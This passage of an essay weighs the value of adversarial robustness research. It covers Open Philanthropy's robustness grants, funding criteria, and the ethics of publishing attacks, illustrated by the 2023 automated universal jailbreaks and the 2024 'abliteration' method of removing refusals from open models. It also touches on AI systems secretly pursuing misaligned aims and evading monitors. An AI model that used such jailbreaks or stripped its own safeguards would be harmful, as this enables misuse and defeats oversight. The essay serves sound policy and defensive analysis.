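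If each of the 9,000 papers took one person six months, the time Carlini imagines for a typical defence, the research behind these gains took 4,500 person-years. Few of those researchers were trying to prevent a catastrophe, so it would be unfair to judge them all by that aim. But a funder who pays for similar work today to reduce catastrophic risk should want a better return.

Better testing would have reduced risk if it changed a decision that mattered. The most direct evidence would be a developer's record that, before release, an adaptive attack broke a safeguard against, say, biological misuse. The developer would then need to have fixed the safeguard or held back the model, and any repaired version would need to have survived a new attack by different people. Even then, the company's own testers might have found the problem without research on adversarial examples, since computer security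 had red teams long before that research began.

A second kind of evidence would be whether defences hold up better against outside attackers when their creators followed the field's advice on testing. In the 2020 study, which allows only a very small comparison, ten of the thirteen papers had tried adaptive attacks and three had not, and all thirteen defences failed. This gives no sign that the advice helps, though the ten may have followed it badly. Repeating the comparison every year with randomly chosen language model defences, attacked by people with no stake in the result, would show whether the share that survives is rising.

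It would also help to know why some companies now protect their models so much better than others. Anthropic, for example, had red teams attack its classifiers at length, as researchers who had studied adversarial images would have recommended. The people who made that decision could say whether the image research influenced them, but as Zhang points out, companies have little incentive to describe their defences in public.

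## What did funders expect from this work, and what did they get?

Some of the money for research on adversarial examples came from people who hoped to prevent a catastrophe. The best-documented case is Open Philanthropy, which made a dozen grants around 2021 for research on robustness "as a means to improve AI safety". The organisation has since changed its name to Coefficient Giving (*2025 Letter from the CEO*, 2026).

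### Twelve grants

The amounts below come from the grant pages of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of its money, and from Longterm Wiki, which copies Open Philanthropy's database.

| Recipient | University | Career stage | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Madry | MIT | Professor | $1,430,000 |
| Ludwig Schmidt | Washington | Early career | $730,000 |
| Wieland Brendel | Tübingen | Early career | $590,000 |
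| Dimitris Tsipras | Stanford | Early career | $330,792 |
| Shibani Santurkar | Stanford | Early career | $330,792 |
| David Wagner | UC Berkeley | Professor | $330,000 |
| Zico Kolter | Carnegie Mellon | Professor | $330,000 |
| Dawn Song | UC Berkeley | Professor | $330,000 |
| Robin Jia | Southern California | Early career | $320,000 |
| Matthias Hein | Tübingen | Professor | $300,000 |
| Cihang Xie | UC Santa Cruz | Early career | $265,000 |
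| Aditi Raghunathan | UC Berkeley | Postdoctoral | $87,829 |

The grants total about $5.4 million. More than a quarter went to Madry, and about half went to the seven researchers who were not yet established professors.

The pages explain very little about how this research was supposed to lower the risk. Only two sentences on Madry's page are about the grant itself. One gives the amount, the recipient and the subject, and the other places the grant within Open Philanthropy's focus on risks from advanced AI. None of the twelve pages names a disaster that the research might prevent or a result that would count as success.

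When Open Philanthropy reimbursed four researchers $2,351 for technology costs, it wrote that their work would speed up progress in worst-case robustness. For a $150,000 grant on machine learning security, Longterm Wiki's *Berryville Institute of Machine Learning — Machine Learning Security Research* records the funder's hope of advancing that field. Both explanations mention only progress in a research field, which is several steps away from reducing the chance of catastrophe.

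The people who investigated the grants did not write these pages, so their reasoning may have been much more detailed. Catherine Olsson investigated at least eight of the twelve, usually with a colleague, and her earlier writing gives some idea of her reasoning. In *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* (2019), she argued that adversarial examples were well worth studying, but that most people's reasons for worrying about them were too literal. She saw them as proof that a type of problem exists. A system is unsafe if its safety depends on a classifier never making an obvious mistake. A funder choosing among projects would need to know which lines of research would yield valuable insights and which were dead ends, and she wrote in a forum post about the essay that much remained to be said about that.

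Open Philanthropy may also have made these grants more to support particular people than to get particular results. Olsson and her colleague Daniel Dewey also handled the 2020 class of its AI fellowship, which set aside about $2.3 million for ten PhD students. Open Philanthropy chose them from more than 380 applicants, partly for their interest in making AI's long-term effects a central focus of their research. Nick Beckstead, who worked on two of the robustness grants, later took a more explicit approach. In a call for proposals on AI alignment, he and Bergal explained their view of the danger at length because they thought researchers who understood it would do more useful work.

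### What the recipients did next

Kolter's grant was followed by the best-known work. In 2023 he and five others published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the source of the automatically generated jailbreaks that O'Gara cited. Until then, most successful jailbreaks had taken a lot of human ingenuity. The team's program got Vicuna, an open model, to produce 99 out of 100 harmful behaviours. Jailbreaks that the program developed on open models also worked on commercial models that the team could not inspect, with a 66% success rate on Google's PaLM-2.

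The attack soon became a standard test for defences. Ren's team included it, under the label GCG, among the jailbreak tests they compared with general capability. Andy Zou, the lead author of the 2023 paper, later developed a defence called circuit breaking, which trains a model on examples of harmful behaviour without first having to find the jailbreaks that would cause it. Open Philanthropy's 2025 guide for applicants listed circuit breaking as one of three promising alternatives to adversarial training.

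Zou and colleagues were much less positive about the older research, writing that the best defences against adversarial images, including Madry's, were "almost never used in practice". Those defences take too much computation, make models less accurate on ordinary inputs and usually stop only a narrow class of attacks. Kolter, a co-author, thus endorsed a poor assessment of the practical value of the research that the grants had paid for.

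Madry developed his adversarial training method before he received his grant, and it held up when Athalye's team tested it in 2018. His later influence came partly through advice and management. He testified at a US House of Representatives hearing in March 2023, and his biography for the hearing, *Dr. Aleksander Mądry, MIT* (2023), describes him as a co-leader of MIT's AI Policy Forum. Later that year he moved to OpenAI to lead its work on preparing for catastrophic risks. Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Either of these OpenAI positions could matter more for safety than any paper on image classifiers.

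Raghunathan was a postdoctoral researcher when she received $87,829. She later became a professor at Carnegie Mellon, where Open Philanthropy gave her another $343,235 to study adversarial examples. If the first grant helped keep her in the field, it may have affected many years of research and the students she trains.

### Did the grants make the difference?

None of this shows that the grants caused what followed. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon, the Center for AI Safety, Google DeepMind and the Bosch Center for AI wrote the 2023 paper. They wrote that the main elements of their attack already existed in very similar forms, and that other researchers had tried automated searches without much success. Someone else might well have found the right combination soon afterwards.

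Madry's subject also had public funding. CPS-VO's *SaTC*, a project record, lists an award to MIT for "Towards Adversarially Robust Machine Learning" from August 2018 to July 2021. The extra $1.43 million may have paid for work that would not otherwise have happened, or freed other funds for something else.

A grant can make little difference even when the research it funds is important. Suppose, with invented figures, that the 2023 paper had a 90% chance of appearing without Kolter's grant and a 95% chance with it. The grant's expected contribution would then be a twentieth of the paper's value. That value could be negative if publishing the attack helped attackers more than defenders.

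The grants also funded only a small part of the field's work. *A qualitative case for LTFF*, an appeal by the Long-Term Future Fund, estimates that $1 million pays for roughly ten person-years of work. At that rate, the twelve grants bought about 54 person-years, or around 1% of the field's rough total of 4,500. University research may cost more or less, but Open Philanthropy would not be responsible for most of what the field achieved or failed to achieve at any plausible price.

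An effect on people's careers would be even harder to detect in a list of publications. A grant might have led a professor to hire a student who cared about catastrophic risk, or to talk with people who did. The best test would compare recipients with researchers who narrowly missed a grant. An easier test would ask recipients what they would have worked on without the money, but people aren't very good at judging this and have some reason to please their funder.

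### A more demanding call in 2025

By 2025 Open Philanthropy was asking for much more from applicants. *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered about $40 million over five months, in grants that would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million. It listed 21 research areas, with stars on eight favourites and daggers on three where proposals would have to clear a high bar. Four of the five adversarial machine learning areas had stars.

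The call described two dangers in some detail. In the first, AI agents with roughly human abilities develop aims that conflict with those of their developers and users. In the second, safety methods that worked on earlier systems fail on much more capable ones. Open Philanthropy told applicants it might ask them to connect their proposals to these dangers.

Most areas in the accompanying guide also had written eligibility criteria, and several of these criteria excluded work that the wording of the earlier grants would have allowed.

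| Research area | What a proposal had to do | What this leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks and unintentional misalignment | Look for inputs that make a model competently pursue a bad goal | Inputs that merely confuse a model |
| Alternatives to adversarial training | Improve the worst-case behaviour of a single model | Filters and monitors placed around the model |
| Backdoors | Assume that the attacker can change the model's weights at will | Defences that stop anyone from planting the backdoor |
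| Robust unlearning | Test whether someone with the weights and some of the removed facts can recover the rest | Methods that only teach a model not to mention what it knows |
| Activation monitoring | Compare probes with strong alternatives, such as a model trained to classify the same cases | Probes tested only against weak competitors |

The first row would exclude most of the classic research on adversarial images, because a classifier that mistakes a cat for guacamole isn't pursuing a goal. Open Philanthropy's page for Raghunathan's second grant had defined adversarial examples as inputs that cause models to make mistakes, but the 2025 guide excluded mistakes from its scope.

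The same rule might have excluded the 2023 jailbreak paper. According to the guide, most jailbreak research only requires a model to comply instead of refusing, which falls short of a competent violation. Zou and colleagues mainly tested whether models would comply, though they studied requests that developers had clearly tried to block, which counted in their favor under the guide. A reviewer applying the criteria strictly could have turned down the most influential work that any of the recipients is known for. A narrow rule can miss one excellent project and still improve the average, but a funder who uses one should expect to lose some good work. Open Philanthropy allowed for this by planning to fund some projects outside the 21 areas.

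The rule about single models has become harder to defend. The guide argued that monitors have flaws of their own, which an attacker or the monitored model may learn to exploit, so the goal should be models that never try to break the rules. By 2026, though, separate classifiers protected some of the models that best resisted jailbreaks. Researchers could still propose monitors under the call's control evaluations area, which covered tests of whether a developer's precautions would stop AI systems that were secretly trying to sabotage it. But the call had no obvious place for a filter meant only to stop human misuse.

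Some readers thought the call still focused too much on measuring problems. A commenter on *Research directions Open Phil wants to fund in technical AI*, a forum version of the guide, complained that only one main area was directly about getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. The commenter admitted that such work would produce fewer papers per dollar because it often needs near-frontier models and a lot of computing power.

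### Would companies do the work anyway?

Many charitable funders compare problems by importance, neglectedness and tractability. Importance is how much good it would do to solve the problem. Tractability is how much of the problem extra effort would solve, and neglectedness is how little effort it already gets. Multiplying the three gives an estimate of what an extra dollar achieves:

$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra dollar}} = \underbrace{\frac{\text{good done}}{\%\text{ of problem solved}}}_{\text{importance}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\%\text{ of problem solved}}{\%\text{ more resources}}}_{\text{tractability}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\%\text{ more resources}}{\text{extra dollar}}}_{\text{neglectedness}}$$

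Suppose companies and governments already spend $500 million a year on jailbreaks and $25 million on detecting hidden aims in models (both figures are invented). Another $1 million would increase the jailbreak budget by 0.2% and the other by 4%. The money would do 20 times as much good if spent on detecting hidden aims, unless jailbreaks are more important or easier to make progress on.

Coefficient Giving still uses this method. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, an advertisement for a training placement with the funder's technical team, lists writing such assessments as a possible task. In 2023, FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* applied the same three tests and rated adversarial robustness low on neglectedness and low to medium on tractability.

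The commercial argument is that this research may not be neglected, because companies have strong reasons to pay for work on jailbreaks and prompt injection themselves. Customers won't let an agent read their email if a stranger's message can take it over, and a chatbot that insults people embarrasses the company that sells it. If companies would have solved a problem anyway, a charity that funds the same research has only saved them money.

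In the comments on the forum post, a sceptic whom others call Fabien made a broader version of this argument about methods for training AI systems. Fabien argued that companies will find and adopt methods that make models more useful without help from safety funders, and won't adopt other methods because the evidence that they reduce risk is too weak. Fabien had low confidence in this argument and later conceded that it was at least somewhat wrong.

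The main reply concerned MONA, a training method meant to stop a model from learning harmful long-term strategies. Companies have little reason to accept its drawbacks while ordinary training works well enough. But if they wait until serious problems appear before trying it, it will probably work badly, because nobody will have learned how to use it. Researchers who practise in advance could make the method usable by the time companies need it. The same could be true of a defence against a kind of attack that nobody has yet carried out.

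Companies may also spend too little on preventing rare disasters because most of the damage would fall on other people. Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of enabling a pandemic that would cost the world $20 trillion. The world's expected loss is $2 billion a year. The company can't lose more than its own value, so its expected loss is at most $50 million a year. If it cared only about money, it would refuse to spend $100 million a year on a safeguard that removed the danger, even though the safeguard would be worth 20 times that to the world. These figures are invented too, and real executives may care about more than money. The gap between the company's loss and the total loss is much smaller for everyday fraud, because customers who lose money can demand compensation or leave.

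Funders therefore have to judge neglectedness for each failure, not for "AI security" as a whole. But the same filter can stop both embarrassing and dangerous answers, so a company that builds one to avoid embarrassment also reduces the danger. Charitable money would add more for failures that cost a company little in normal business, such as the misuse of open-weight models after someone has removed their safeguards.

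Another reply is that companies may keep what they learn to themselves. A charity can require publication, which lets competitors use a defence and outsiders check it. This is a good reason to fund independent testing but a weaker reason to fund more defences, because the least protected models in FAR.AI's July 2026 tests lacked defences that were already public.

### What other funders ask for

Other funders have different aims. The US National Science Foundation gave $180,000 to Yue Xing at Michigan State University for a project on adversarial training. AI Analytics' *Statistical Understanding of Adversarial Training in Neural Networks* justifies the project by its contribution to theory and algorithms. The work includes a theory of adversarial training in two-layer networks, which are far simpler than any modern chatbot, and methods for making larger models more robust when people adapt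 them to new tasks. That contribution is a good reason for a science agency to fund the project. It becomes a weak reason only if someone later presents the project as protection against catastrophe without explaining how it would reduce that risk.

The Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller charity, stresses who does the work. It supports early-stage safety researchers outside the major AI companies, helps people change careers, and wants to balance the companies' influence with independent voices. This partly answers the commercial argument, since a company is unlikely to pay somebody to criticise it. In *Recommendations for technical AI safety research directions*, Anthropic's alignment team applies almost the opposite test to outside research, asking what AI developers will find useful for the safety of their future systems. Developers are likely to use research that passes this test, but they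 may also have been the most likely to do it anyway.

Some funders pay for a specific product. In June 2025, Song received $3.39 million, ten times her earlier grant, to build a test of how well AI models can carry out every stage of a cyberattack. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Cyberoffense Benchmark* states the grant's purpose, so anyone can later check whether the test exists and whether developers use it. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call also pointed applicants to a bounty that Britain's AI Security Institute offered for new evaluations.

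Coefficient Giving has since started spending much faster. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), by the head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking, reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and building up the field, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, about 65 times the total of the twelve robustness grants. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides its main investigator. The funder is moving faster because it thinks AI may transform the world within a few years and that money arriving too late will do little good.

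### Has anyone checked the results?

Published evaluations of past grants are much rarer than announcements of new ones. *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021* (Karnofsky, 2021) lists the robustness grants among the year's highlights. Open Philanthropy made these grants while its work on evaluating impact was "temporarily deprioritized," which the review attributes to staff changes and a decision to concentrate on finding new causes. Open Philanthropy expected little progress on evaluation in 2021.

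In October 2024, an outside analyst spent a few hours sorting Open Philanthropy's grants by subject. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* found that evaluations and benchmarks made up 68% of the funder's technical safety grants that year. Funding for everything else had fallen from $62 million in 2022 to a projected $11 million. The analyst usually classified grants by name and did not examine what they had achieved. Peter Favaloro, who made such grants at Open Philanthropy, partly explained this in a forum comment, writing that a shortage of technical grantmakers had held the work back and that the team had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund.

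The analyst also worried that a better understanding of dangerous AI systems would not stop anyone from building them or make anyone act once they existed. Song's benchmark could fail in this way. It would succeed as a product if developers ran it on every new model, but it would reduce risk only if a bad result led one of them to add safeguards or delay a release. A funder could ask developers whether they would do either, for a small fraction of the benchmark's $3.39 million cost.

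## When does publishing an attack do more harm than good?

Publishing an attack, as Kolter and his colleagues did in 2023, can help developers fix a weakness or help criminals exploit it. People in computer security have argued for decades about when to publish attacks, and AI researchers took many of their habits from that debate.

### Two traditions from computer security

*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) describes two traditions for disclosing security flaws. Under full disclosure, a researcher publishes the flaw, which warns users and forces the vendor (the company that makes the product) to act. Under coordinated disclosure, also called responsible disclosure, the researcher tells the vendor privately and allows time for a fix before publishing. Practitioners have argued for full disclosure, while vendors and emergency response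 teams have preferred coordination.

One of those teams, CERT/CC in the United States, has taken reports since 1988. Gleave and his co-author Rich Barton-Cooper explain that it arranges fixes among all affected vendors under an embargo and then publishes an advisory, so no single vendor can keep a flaw secret permanently. Coordination works partly because of the threat of full disclosure, since a vendor has much more reason to fix a flaw if the researcher will publish it in three months anyway.

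Both traditions assume that somebody can fix the flaw. A typical software bug is a mistake in particular lines of code, so the vendor can correct it and users can install the update. But a jailbreak usually exploits a general weakness in how a model learned to refuse. The developer can block the exact wording a researcher reports, but a different wording may still work.

The same jailbreak may work on several companies' models, so a researcher who tells only one company may leave the others exposed. Nobody can recall the weights of an open model. The developer can release a safer version, but people will keep their copies of the old one. Closed models are easier to update than even ordinary software, because a fix on the developer's servers reaches every user at once, but finding a fix is hard.

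### Who gains from publication?

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that AI researchers imported their conclusions about publishing from the debate over software. Publishing software flaws often helps defenders more than attackers, but they say nobody can assume the same of AI research. Their framework compares what publication adds for each side, and most of it comes down to four questions:

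1. Could attackers find the attack anyway?
2. Can defenders do anything about it?
3. How fast can they do it?
4. Does the fix reach everyone who needs it?

The answers interact, and a simple calculation shows how. Suppose attackers would discover a flaw by themselves after $A$ months. A fix reaches most users after $F_p$ months if the researcher publishes immediately, and after $F_s$ months if the researcher stays silent. The time during which attackers know about the flaw and most users have no fix is then

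$$E_{\text{published}} = F_p, \qquad E_{\text{silent}} = \max(0,\; F_s - A)$$

The table gives both results for four cases over five years. All the figures are invented.

| Case | Months until attackers find it | Months until a fix, if published | Months until a fix, if silent | Exposed months if published | Exposed months if silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software bug, and the vendor does nothing without pressure | 6 | 2 | 24 | 2 | 18 |
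| Software bug, and the vendor is already preparing a fix | 6 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Open-weight model, no fix possible | 12 | never | never | 60 | 48 |
| Open-weight model, no fix possible | never | never | never | 60 | 0 |

Full disclosure is better than silence when the vendor is negligent and worse when the vendor is diligent. A private report with a three-month deadline does well in both cases. The negligent vendor ignores the report, the researcher publishes in month three, and users are exposed for two months. The diligent vendor finishes the fix in time, so users aren't exposed.

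For the open-weight models, the same deadline only delays the problem by three months. Publication can't shorten the exposure because no fix ever arrives, so the harm it does depends entirely on whether attackers would have found the attack anyway. The calculation also treats every month as equally dangerous, which is wrong if models keep improving. If attackers would have found the attack within a year, publication lets them use it only during the first 12 months, when the models are least capable, but if they would never have found it, they can also use it on all the later, more capable models that share the weakness.

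Researchers often say that if they don't publish an attack, another lab soon will. Shevlane and Dafoe don't think this should count as a reason to publish. If every lab reasons this way, none will hold anything back, even if they would all prefer a rule requiring everyone to do so. Shevlane and Dafoe would instead ask whether people outside the research community would find the attack. That is the right question for a conference or field setting its rules, but it is less useful to a single researcher, whose silence may achieve nothing if a rival publishes next month.

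### The case for openness and the case for restraint

Secrecy hides weak defences as well as attacks. Because outsiders had the papers and often the code, they were able to discover that most published defences against adversarial examples didn't work. Rando and colleagues worry that they can't test the secret defences around commercial chatbots in the same way. Secrecy may not even protect much, since an automated search usually beat the MELON defence without access to its design.

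Publication also informs people other than the developer. A government deciding whether to restrict open-weight models needs to know how easily people can remove the models' safeguards. Publishing an attack that has no fix can still reduce risk in this way, but only if it changes somebody's decision.

The more harm an attack could do, the stronger the case for withholding it. Happe and colleagues conclude that if a tool lowers the barrier to misuse much more than it aids defence, its makers should withhold it, even though this goes against the ethos of full disclosure. They suggest borrowing from biology, where institutions oversee research that could help someone make a weapon. Before anyone publishes a new security model, a review board could judge whether it might spread dangerous abilities. They point out that a biological laboratory is expensive to set up, whereas copying an AI model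 costs almost nothing. A paper with no new science can therefore do harm just by making a known attack cheaper.

Legal limits have gone badly in the past. In 2013, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control agreement, added intrusion software to their list of controlled goods. Critics said the rule obstructed ordinary defensive work, such as sharing details of flaws across borders. The United States declined to implement it as written, and the members later narrowed it.

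Researchers can also publish only part of a result. They can say that an attack exists, which models it affects and how often it works, but leave out the prompts and the code. Gleave and Barton-Cooper propose something like this for jailbreaks once the developer has fixed the problem or had a reasonable time to do so. Readers then can't check the claim, which is a serious loss because automated judges often mistake useless answers for harmful ones. Some trusted outsider would have to see the full version.

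### The 2023 jailbreaks that worked on several chatbots

On Thursday 27 July 2023, Zou and colleagues published their automatically generated jailbreaks, some of which worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. They had told OpenAI, Google and Anthropic about the methods earlier that week, according to Metz (2023), who covered the paper for the *New York Times*. That embargo was much shorter than the months that are normal for software.

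The team thought it right to disclose the research in full "despite the risks involved". They released the method and the code, but Metz reports that they held back some of the jailbreaks they had found. They gave two main reasons for publishing. The first was that the techniques were simple, had appeared in similar forms before and "ultimately would be discoverable by any dedicated team". The second was that hand-written jailbreaks were already circulating widely, so publishing would add little harm for the time being.

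The companies blocked the specific jailbreaks in the paper. WIRED reported that the companies had not worked out how to block such attacks in general, and that Kolter sent the magazine new ones that worked on both ChatGPT and Bard. "We have thousands of these," he said. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was still working on the problem, including on ways to spot unusual activity, and Anthropic's head of policy told Metz that there was more to do.

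In terms of the four questions, defenders could act within days and their fix reached every user, but it stopped only the jailbreaks they had seen. A longer embargo would have helped little, because no company had a general fix to prepare. Attackers could probably have found the method anyway, although "any dedicated team" includes other university labs, which Shevlane and Dafoe would leave out. The argument about existing jailbreaks is stronger, because in 2023 someone who wanted a forbidden answer could copy a hand-written jailbreak without running a program.

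This paper mostly benefited other researchers, who gained a standard test and, later, defences such as circuit breaking. Companies have since put classifiers around their strongest models, but the paper may not have prompted this, since many other jailbreaks gave them the same reason to do it.

Later work also raised doubts about how reliably the attack worked. A 2024 paper on refusal cites Meade and colleagues for the view that it is unclear how well jailbreaks developed on open models carry over to closed ones. If they carry over poorly, the attack paper was less useful to criminals but also gave less cause for alarm. The team's decision to publish looks right on balance, mainly because the models of 2023 could do little damage. But the team wrote that the risks would grow as people built systems that act on a model's output without supervision.

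### The 2024 finding about refusal

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which cites Meade, is a harder case. It examined a range of open chat models and found that refusal in each one depended on a single direction in the model's activations. Anyone who has the weights can therefore remove a model's refusals and leave its other abilities almost unchanged. People now call this abliteration. The Long-Term Future Fund paid two of the researchers.

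The ethics statement from Arditi's team uses the first of the four questions. Retraining was already a well-known way to strip the safeguards from an open model. The new method was simpler and cost less than $5 for a model with 70 billion parameters. The team accepted that this "marginally lowers the bar" but did not believe it substantially changed the risk of releasing open models.

The cost comparison supports them. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) cites a team that removed most of the safeguards from a model of the same size by retraining it for under $200. An extra $195 would not have stopped someone with a serious plan to cause mass harm. The idea was also not entirely new, because two members of the team had written about an earlier version of the project in 2023.

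Coordinated disclosure could not have done much, because thousands of people already had the models. Defenders had to use the finding to build better models, and several have tried. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, trained small models to explain at length why they were refusing. Abliteration lowered these models' refusal rates by at most 10%, compared with 70 to 80% for ordinary models. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, tried to make the refusal direction harder to find and had less success. This defence improved refusal scores after an attack by 2.16 points on one model and 14.70 on another, but it reduced the second model's usefulness more.

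Work on defences continued through the autumn of 2026. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) says that most existing defences require extra training, and proposes one that a developer can add to a finished model. *INSEP* (2026) lists the attacks that each earlier defence was tested against in its own paper. Defences against adversarial images also looked good in their own papers' tests, until somebody designed attacks for them.

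Other researchers have found that refusal is more complicated than the 2024 title suggests. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, such as declining a dangerous request and admitting to lacking an ability, and found a distinct direction for each, although the directions share a core. *Minionese* (2026) describes work by Zhao and colleagues that separated how a model represents a request's harmfulness from whether it refuses. A jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful while complying with it. A developer could perhaps monitor for that signal, which would be a real gain for closed models.

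A defence protects only future models whose developers adopt it, not the copies that people already have. Someone can still try retraining the protected models.

### How far did models without refusals spread?

Models modified to comply with unsafe requests usually do so. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, 20 modified models complied with such requests 80.0% of the time on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. Some of the 20 were modified by methods other than abliteration.

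There are also many uncensored models. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched the model-sharing site Hugging Face for those published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It counted 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies made by other people, mostly for ordinary computers. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of how criminals use such models, identified more than 11,000. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report, counted only models labelled as abliterated and found over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024.

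The 2024 paper doesn't explain the timing of this growth well. People were already publishing models without refusals in January 2024, five months before the paper appeared. The sharpest rise came almost a year and a half after it, when someone released a free tool that automates abliteration. According to 10a Labs, people produced about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before the tool and about 338 a month afterwards. The number of people who had ever published one rose from roughly 640 to over 1,055.

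The tool may not account for the whole rise. It produced 54% of new originals in early 2026. About 155 a month still came from other or unknown methods, which is well above the old rate. For about a fifth of the originals, the page doesn't show how their makers removed the refusals. The totals are rough, because a language model sorted the search results in a single pass and nobody checked its accuracy.

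The paper made the tool possible, or at least possible sooner. Arditi's team compared their method with retraining, which was already cheap, and were probably right that it gave a determined attacker little extra help. It helped people with no technical skill more, once someone else had turned it into software. An ethics statement limited to what an expert could do with the result on the day of publication leaves this out. The technique also works on newer and more capable models, so its effect on risk isn't limited to the models of 2024. Their ethics statement did include a warning that the risk of misuse could become significant in the near future.

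Another 10a Labs finding suggests that the number of models matters less than it seems. The firm found 1,643 public programs that run on models without refusals, and its classifier labelled a quarter of them as openly malicious. People began producing these programs much faster in mid-2025, before the tool existed and at about the time it became easy to run such models at home. A would-be criminal needs only one good model, so having many more adds very little.

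Taking models down doesn't help much either. Hugging Face no longer hosts the models of one account that had published 936 compressed copies, but 10a Labs says that other copies remain elsewhere. This is the reverse of the situation in the fourth question, because the attack spreads easily and there is no way to distribute a fix to the copies.

Evidence of actual harm is anecdotal. NPR describes a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an abliterated model to research explosives for an attack on a skyscraper. It also describes legitimate uses, including security research. NPR reports that members of the US House of Representatives attended a demonstration of abliterated models in April 2026. If the demonstration leads to better decisions about releasing open models, the 2024 paper will have contributed to them.

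### What researchers report about misuse

Both of these teams discussed the risk of publishing. To find out how common that is in one area, *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) examined 54 papers on AI agents that break into computer systems. Happe and Cito kept 35 of the 215 results from a June 2026 search of an academic paper database, and another 19 of the 186 papers that cite two early works in the field. They included only papers whose main contribution was a working agent, which excluded benchmarks and tests of what models can do.

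Happe scored each paper on 11 criteria taken from the rules of leading security conferences and from the Menlo Report, a US government guide to ethics in computing research. Two language models also scored the papers, and Happe and Cito reviewed every disagreement.

In 57% of the papers, the researchers acknowledged that their agent was dual use, but they reported a concrete countermeasure in only 15%. These countermeasures included restricting access to the code for security reasons and advising defenders on how to resist AI attackers in particular. Counting general security advice as a countermeasure raises the share to just under a third. Almost all the researchers (91%) described how they protected their own laboratory from the agent.

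The gap between 57% and 15% looks worse than it is. The study covers only what researchers wrote down, and 43% of the papers don't mention whether the code is available. Some of those teams may have kept it private to prevent misuse. On Happe and Cito's most generous reading, 70% of the papers have some countermeasure. Only one of the 54 papers reported new software flaws, which its researchers disclosed. Most of the other teams therefore had no vendor to warn. General advice is also a reasonable response to an agent that only automates known attacks.

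The handling of jailbreaks is harder to excuse. In nine papers, researchers bypassed a model's safeguards to make their agent work, and none of the papers mentions telling the model's developer. Happe and Cito think people in this field have come to treat such bypasses as routine. Researchers who released code or prompts acknowledged dual use more often (70%) than those who didn't (44%).

### Conference and developer rules

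Most of these papers came out before the main security conferences tightened their rules. Happe and Cito compared the 2026 requirements of six conferences. "Conditional" covers both rules that apply only in some cases and steps that a conference encourages but doesn't require.

| Conference | Separate ethics section | Weighing benefits against harms | Steps to reduce harm | Reporting flaws to vendors |
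|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Required | Required | Required | Conditional |
| IEEE S&P | Required | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| NDSS | Conditional | Required | Conditional | Conditional |
| ACM CCS | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| IEEE EuroS&P | None | Required | None | None |
| ACM AsiaCCS | None | None | None | None |

All six conferences reserve the right to reject a paper on ethical grounds, although EuroS&P and AsiaCCS explain their ethics requirements in only a sentence or two. USENIX Security has the most demanding rules. It requires researchers to explain why they decided to go ahead, and to either reduce the harms they identify or list the ones that remain.

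Happe and Cito doubt that the rules will make much difference, because researchers can satisfy most of them by writing about harm. A team that tests its agent in an isolated laboratory and finds no new flaws has nothing to disclose and no need for an ethics review, even if anyone can download the finished agent. They would also require researchers to help defenders and to report jailbreaks to the model's developer. All six conferences are security conferences, but much jailbreak research appears at machine learning conferences, which set their own rules.

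Developers may make it difficult for researchers to report a jailbreak. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Gleave and Barton-Cooper, who find and report jailbreaks themselves, write that the company must first accept the researcher into its programme, the researcher must sign a confidentiality agreement, and the company grades the report by standards it doesn't publish. Anthropic's agreement covers even flaws the company has already fixed. It is also unclear whether the agreements let researchers warn other companies whose models have the same weakness, so the warning may not reach them.

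Anthropic treats hacking differently. Anyone can report a jailbreak that gets Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks, and Anthropic neither pays for these reports nor requires a confidentiality agreement. Researchers can tell other affected companies, and can publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. Gleave and Barton-Cooper attribute this openness to outside pressure, because the US government had cut off access to the model days after its launch over an alleged jailbreak. According to an Axios report quoted by Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, one way to resolve the dispute would be to make sure nobody can jailbreak Anthropic's models, but perfect resistance may be impossible.

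Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from the programmes they run for security flaws. Google argues that jailbreaks don't suit such programmes because fixing them takes long-term work by several disciplines. Gleave and Barton-Cooper reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. If Google is right, privately reporting a jailbreak achieves less than reporting a software flaw, but it still tells the company what attackers can do. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

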